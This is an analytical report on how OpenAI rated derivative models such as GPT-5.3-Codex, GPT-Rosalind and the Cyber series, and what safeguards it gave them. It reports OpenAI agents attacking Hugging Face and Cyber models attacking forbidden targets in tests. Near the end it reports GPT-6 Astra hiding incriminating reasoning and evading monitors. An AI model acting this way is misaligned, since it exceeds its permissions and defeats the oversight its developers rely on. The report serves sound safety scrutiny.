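If OpenAI had given GPT-5.3-Codex the same rating as the last general model, GPT-5.2, it would have released the coding model without the protections for High capability. The mistake would have lasted at least 28 days, until the release of GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI never made a GPT-5.3 Thinking, so nobody can test how much of the increase in capability came from coding training and how much from other improvements since GPT-5.2. Deep research had a similar problem because it ran on an early version of o3 that OpenAI hadn't yet released. A company may use its newest work first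 in a specialised product, which then isn't really based on the last general model.

### GPT-5 loses its High label in biology

Twelve days later, OpenAI added a section on a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, to the GPT-5.4 report. In it, OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 had not reached High in biology. GPT-5-Codex had inherited its biology label from GPT-5 without new tests.

OpenAI relied on a randomised trial in which novices tried virology tasks in a real laboratory. Some had only the internet, while others also had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5 in the later part of the study. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

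This trial is much closer to the High threshold than quiz scores are, but OpenAI's description of it as "compelling evidence" seems too strong. The pooled estimate was that AI multiplied success by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with both a slight disadvantage and a large benefit. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level, and by the same standard this interval hardly rules out High for GPT-5. OpenAI kept the High label for its later and more capable models, but placed GPT-5.4 mini, which scored about the same as GPT-5 in biology, below High.

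### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Under the framework, a High label in cybersecurity, unlike one in biology, also requires safeguards for large-scale internal use. These protect against a misaligned model, which might deceive its developers or sabotage their work. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. The group argued that OpenAI had therefore also broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

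OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said that the framework requires these safeguards only when a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and had included a note on its intended meaning in the model's system card.

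Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already led international benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

OpenAI conceded that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests work in a command-line terminal. Some of its own evidence suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy. OpenAI had cited the model's "improved long-horizon autonomy" when explaining the cyber-range results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tested the model, found that it was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. Irregular's results support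 OpenAI's position, because the model completed none of the long attack scenarios.

OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about hacking. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level, but left out the additional safeguards because it had no evidence of long-range autonomy. If those safeguards were required, OpenAI probably didn't have them. It had monitored its internal use of Codex for five months, but only after the fact. It acknowledged that this wouldn't be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

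The California Attorney General's office told Fortune it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No public ruling or penalty seems to have followed, so the legal question is unresolved.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model were among those behind the attack on Hugging Face. The public broadcaster KQED reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions. Both models came after GPT-5.3-Codex, so the incident doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February. But Calvin and the Midas Project's founder told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI now appeared to have a model that met the Critical criteria.

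## Re-testing one field and inheriting the rest: GPT-Rosalind and the Cyber models

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is a version of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, with extra training for biology and drug research. OpenAI released it to vetted organisations on 3 June 2026 and, unusually, gave a separate reason for its verdict in each risk category. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) rates the model High but below Critical in biology, based on new tests. OpenAI found its hacking ability to be at or below GPT-5.5's but published no scores. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI relied on GPT-5.5's verdict of below High, because the extra training data was about biology rather than AI research.

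codex-1 got nearly the opposite treatment. It was a coding model, and OpenAI published no new results for hacking or AI research, the two categories its training was most likely to affect. With GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI concentrated its testing on the field it had trained the model for.

### Six biology tests

GPT-5.5 was already High in biology, so the main question was whether the extra training had taken the new model to Critical, the level that covers helping an expert develop a new kind of threat. Four of the six tests cover laboratory troubleshooting and background knowledge, which novices lack. The other two, on protein binding and DNA design, are closer to what an expert would need.

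| Test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (published protocols) | 36.4% | 37.3% | 36.7% |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished protocols) | 53.3% | 44.1% | 49.6% |
| Biorisk knowledge | 81.1% | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 51.2% | 53.7% | 55.3% |
| Protein binding (threshold 50%) | 3.13% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| DNA design (threshold 80%) | 13.64% | 13.82% | 16.5% |

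OpenAI writes that the new model matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every test except virology. In its figures, the model was also slightly behind on ProtocolQA and DNA design, but only by one question in 108 and one prompt in 550, so the statement is fair in substance. The 2.5-point gap in virology could easily be chance too.

The largest gain was on TroubleshootingBench, for which scientists wrote up protocols they had used themselves and described what would go wrong after a realistic mistake. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored nine points higher than its parent, a difference of about 14 of the 156 questions. That is slightly inside the margin of error if one treats the two scores as independent, but the margin should be narrower because both models answered the same questions. The improvement is probably real, since there was a similar gain (63.2% against 55.8%) on a separate benchmark of practical lab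 work, which OpenAI built to measure the product's usefulness.

On the biorisk questions, OpenAI scores the answer a model gives most often in 32 attempts. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored above 80%, the experts' consensus score that OpenAI had used as a baseline for earlier models, and GPT-5.5 scored just below it. This result would have needed explaining if GPT-5.5 had been rated below High, but it changed nothing because GPT-5.5 was already rated High.

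OpenAI's existing GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computation as GPT-5.5 when it answers, beat the specialised GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on four of the six tests, including virology. OpenAI expected this because it hadn't trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 specifically on virology or on creating biological threats.

**The protein test** is the harder of the two design tests to interpret. The model receives five similar candidate proteins, only one of which binds to the target, and isn't told how many bind. Standard prediction software had rated all five as likely binders. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 solved 3.13% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, about eight times its parent's rate. If there is one task for each of the 492 binding sites in the data, that is about 15 tasks, compared with two for its parent.

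Both scores are very low. If success means sorting all five proteins correctly, a model that flipped a coin for each one would succeed at least once in four attempts about 12% of the time.

OpenAI chose 50% as its threshold for concern because errors compound over a long project. If each of three steps works half the time, all three succeed 12.5% of the time, but if each works 3.13% of the time, all three succeed only about three times in 100,000. This is a sensible reason to set a fairly high threshold, but it doesn't explain why the threshold should be 50%, and by August OpenAI was using 30% for what appears to be the same test.

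In the DNA test, the model designs sequences that particular proteins should attach to, and OpenAI compares them with the output of Ledidi, a design program that anyone can download for free. The threshold is beating Ledidi 80% of the time. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did so 13.64% of the time, so it was still much worse than Ledidi at this task.

### Does biology training leave other skills alone?

On AI self-improvement, OpenAI infers that training a model on biology shouldn't make it better at AI research. Some of the best support for this comes from the biology results, where the training didn't raise the model's score in virology, a neighbouring field. If the new skills didn't carry over to virology, they are unlikely to have carried over to machine learning.

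The hacking result is also relevant, because hacking and AI research both require coding and long stretches of independent work. If the extra training had improved those general skills, the model should have become better at hacking. But without scores, it is hard to know how strong this evidence is. As with o3 Operator, OpenAI doesn't say whether it tested a version without refusals.

The weak point is the word "unrelated", which describes the data's subject, not the skills the data teaches. One of OpenAI's benchmarks for the product requires a model to plan a long genomics analysis, check the data, build a statistical model and correct its mistakes. An AI researcher does much the same with different data. If the training included practice at such tasks, some of what the model learned could be useful in AI research. The measured improvement on that benchmark was small, from 20.4% to 21.6%,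 although GPT-Rosalind-5.5 used 31% fewer tokens.

Skills may also carry over in the other direction, from coding to biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, reports that general-purpose models designed proteins by reasoning and writing code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding on five targets. These models may have learned from a lot of protein data, so the result doesn't prove that coding skill turns into biological skill. But it does weaken the inference that training on data about one field changes a model's abilities only in that field, especially for coding models that inherit a biology verdict.

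The inherited verdict that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was below High in AI self-improvement was very probably correct. In the summer, OpenAI found that none of its newer, general GPT-5.6 models reached High, and it would be surprising if a biology fine-tune of the older GPT-5.5 had. OpenAI couldn't have known this in June, but it could have checked with little effort by running one or two of its automated AI-research tests. The EU's Code of Practice calls for about that much before a developer treats a new model as no riskier than an old one.

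### The same High label with different safeguards

GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 have the same rating in biology, but OpenAI gives them different safeguards. It trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and left out the automated monitors that can block a dangerous answer from its flagship models in real time. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 still refuses malicious requests for meaningful help with making a biological weapon, and it keeps GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking.

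OpenAI's main protection is controlling who gets the model. Applicants must show that they do legitimate research, have proper oversight and can keep their access secure. OpenAI also verifies the identity of businesses and screens them for compliance problems. Customers have to limit access to staff who need it and guard against misuse by insiders. OpenAI monitors for misuse and can withdraw access.

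This arrangement fits the High threshold fairly well, because that threshold concerns novices and few novices work with approved access at a drug company. Refusals would mostly hinder the scientists OpenAI built the model for. But the Critical threshold matters more when the customers are experts, because it concerns what experts could do with the model's help. The low scores on the two design tests are therefore more important for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 than for a model used mostly by the public.

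The case also shows why OpenAI can't assume that a parent model's safeguards carry over with its verdict. Under the framework, a release needs no new review if an existing Safeguards Report already covers the risks. GPT-5.5's protections included broader refusals and real-time blocking, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 has neither. OpenAI would therefore have needed a new safeguards plan even if the two models had scored the same on every test, and the Safety Advisory Group approved one.

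OpenAI published no evidence of how well that plan works. It reported how many dangerous answers ChatGPT agent's monitor caught in tests, but for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 it gave no figures on how many applicants it turns away or how long it would take to notice a stolen account. Without real-time blocking, a thief with a customer's login could start getting answers at once, and later monitoring could only limit the damage.

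OpenAI has since widened access. An update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) took the product out of research preview on 11 September and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide. A month later, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for eligible university groups. A university lab is presumably harder to secure than a company because students come and go. When vetting is the main safeguard, any change in who qualifies for access changes the safeguards, even if the weights stay the same.

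OpenAI followed with GPT-Rosalind-6 on 30 October. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) keeps the four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting but replaces the two on protein binding and DNA design with four new ones, mostly about predicting how proteins and viruses behave. It also has separate sections on cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, which OpenAI had covered in only a sentence or two for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. As with ChatGPT agent, the new tests can measure progress since the previous model only if OpenAI runs that model on them too.

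### Security models that refuse less

Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, counts four security models OpenAI released in 2026, starting with GPT-5.4-Cyber in April. They exist largely because ordinary models refuse too much. A security tester often has to show that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will fix it, and a request for help with that looks a lot like a criminal's. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) notes that many defenders had faced high refusal rates. Trusted access to GPT-5.5 helped, but OpenAI still blocked activities like credential theft and malware deployment, even for vetted users.

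The June update to GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to be both more permissive and more capable, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). The two are difficult to separate in a test score. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* reports that the updated model scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 refused some of the tasks, part of that gain came from fewer refusals.

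GPT-5.6-Cyber, from August, is a version of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measures how often several models complete advanced security requests instead of refusing them. Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for defenders, offers general models without the usual outside filters in its Blue tier and the specialised models in its Red tier.

| Model | Requests completed |
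|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the filters around Sol made almost no difference, so nearly all of its refusals must come from the model itself. Changing that took more training. But OpenAI designed this test to measure the effect of that training, and probably chose requests that Sol tends to refuse. On another benchmark, which requires a complete attack on a piece of browser software in a controlled setting, Sol with Daybreak Blue did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard limits, which Sol could hardly have done if it refused 98% of such work.

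### Capability and willingness

If a model can do a share *c* of a set of tasks and is willing to attempt a share *w*, and its ability and willingness are unrelated, a user gets useful help on about *c* × *w* of the tasks. With an invented *c* of 60% for both models and the completion rates above as *w*, a user of Sol would get help with 0.9% of the tasks and a user of GPT-5.6-Cyber with 57%.

OpenAI's capability verdict is about *c*. Testers try to measure it with a helpful-only model, for which *w* is close to 100%. If they measure the parent's *c* correctly, training a derivative to refuse less can't make the verdict wrong, because the parent was already tested with almost no refusals. If they tested a version of the parent that still refused, the score could be far too low, and the derivative would need new tests even if it had learned nothing new.

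The change in *w* still matters for the release decision, because refusals are part of the protection that makes a High model acceptable to release, and OpenAI had deliberately removed most of them. In *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular tested Sol without its normal protections, and the model found and exploited serious, previously unknown flaws in several real systems. It solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios but only 19 of 197 challenges in a harder set. Irregular warned against treating these results as a direct measure of how the protected model could be misused. That warning applies much less to GPT-5.6-Cyber, because its users get a model close to the one Irregular tested.

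OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to improve at several hacking tasks, so *c* might have changed as well. It tested the model's hacking ability before launch and rated it High but not Critical, the same as Sol. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on ExploitGym and at judging how serious a newly found flaw was, but worse on a test of finding flaws and reporting them. OpenAI attributes the worse result to the model's shorter reports.

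The model's results outside benchmarks are more striking. OpenAI used it to find more than 400 flaws in one popular operating system's kernel, along with serious problems in a database and a mobile operating system. The Critical threshold requires that a model be able to break into hardened systems without human help. These discoveries don't establish that GPT-5.6-Cyber could do this, since human researchers took part in the work and finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it. But they are close enough to the threshold that OpenAI should have explained where the model fell short.

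At launch, OpenAI published only a short statement of the rating and promised a system card. That was a strange order for a model that differed so much from its parent in the area where it could do the most harm. It is also unclear whether a fine-tune that raises completion from 1.5% to 95% counts as a substantial modification, which would require a report under California's SB 53.

OpenAI did tighten access. Daybreak customers go through identity checks and agree to limits on use, and from September individual users needed a physical security key. These measures do more to address misuse by people than to stop an agent from attacking the wrong system while working for an honest customer. OpenAI acknowledged that risk for models with reduced safeguards.

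### A parent at Critical

The stakes are higher for derivatives of the next parent model, GPT-6 Astra. In August, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical hacking ability in the unfinished model. It had reached a firmer conclusion by the release on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as meeting the Critical threshold. OpenAI made a weaker claim when it first treated a model as High in biology or cybersecurity, citing a lack of definitive evidence.

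The new protections cover both OpenAI's and its customers' use of Astra. OpenAI isolated the model more strictly, encrypted saved copies of its weights, and monitored everything it did internally, including its written reasoning. Astra also had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. For customers, OpenAI monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports slightly more restrained results. Astra succeeded in all of Irregular's tests of network attacks and of finding and exploiting flaws, where Sol had succeeded in 94% and 85% respectively. It was barely better than Sol at evading detection (52% against 51%), and it made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The definition of Critical also refers to hardened targets, although Irregular's standard for "fully hardened" may be stricter than OpenAI's.

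GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November, is a version of Astra for authorised vulnerability research. This time OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* linked to a system card on launch day. Riley reports that OpenAI rated the model Critical in cybersecurity, like its parent, and found it better than Astra on most hacking tasks. Irregular also tested it and found the two broadly comparable, though GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. Irregular's tests could easily fail to show a gain, because Astra had already scored 100% on two of the measures. In an early project on the Firefox browser, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, rated high severity.

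The cybersecurity rating was already Critical, the framework's highest level, so no test result could have raised it. Inheriting that rating therefore carried no risk of rating the model too low, as inheriting "below High" always does. New capability tests were still useful for deciding whether Astra's safeguards were strong enough for a model that was better at hacking.

OpenAI therefore had more to learn from testing the model's behaviour. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult task alongside easy targets it has no permission to attack. Without special safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked a forbidden target in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. With those instructions, GPT-6 Cyber's observed rate was zero.

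This is a big improvement, but small rates add up for an agent that works constantly. At 0.07%, a customer with 1,000 such runs would have about a 50% chance of at least one violation. Ordinary work rarely offers such tempting targets, so the rate in practice should be lower. A measured rate of zero also leaves some doubt, since no violations in 1,000 runs would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

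Monitoring is supposed to catch the remaining cases, but GPT-6 Cyber may have inherited a weakness here from its parent, Astra. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests of this kind, and it found Astra less likely than Sol overall to violate security limits. OpenAI initially limited GPT-6 Cyber to a select group of customers in Daybreak Red and, by default, accepted API requests only from networks it had approved.
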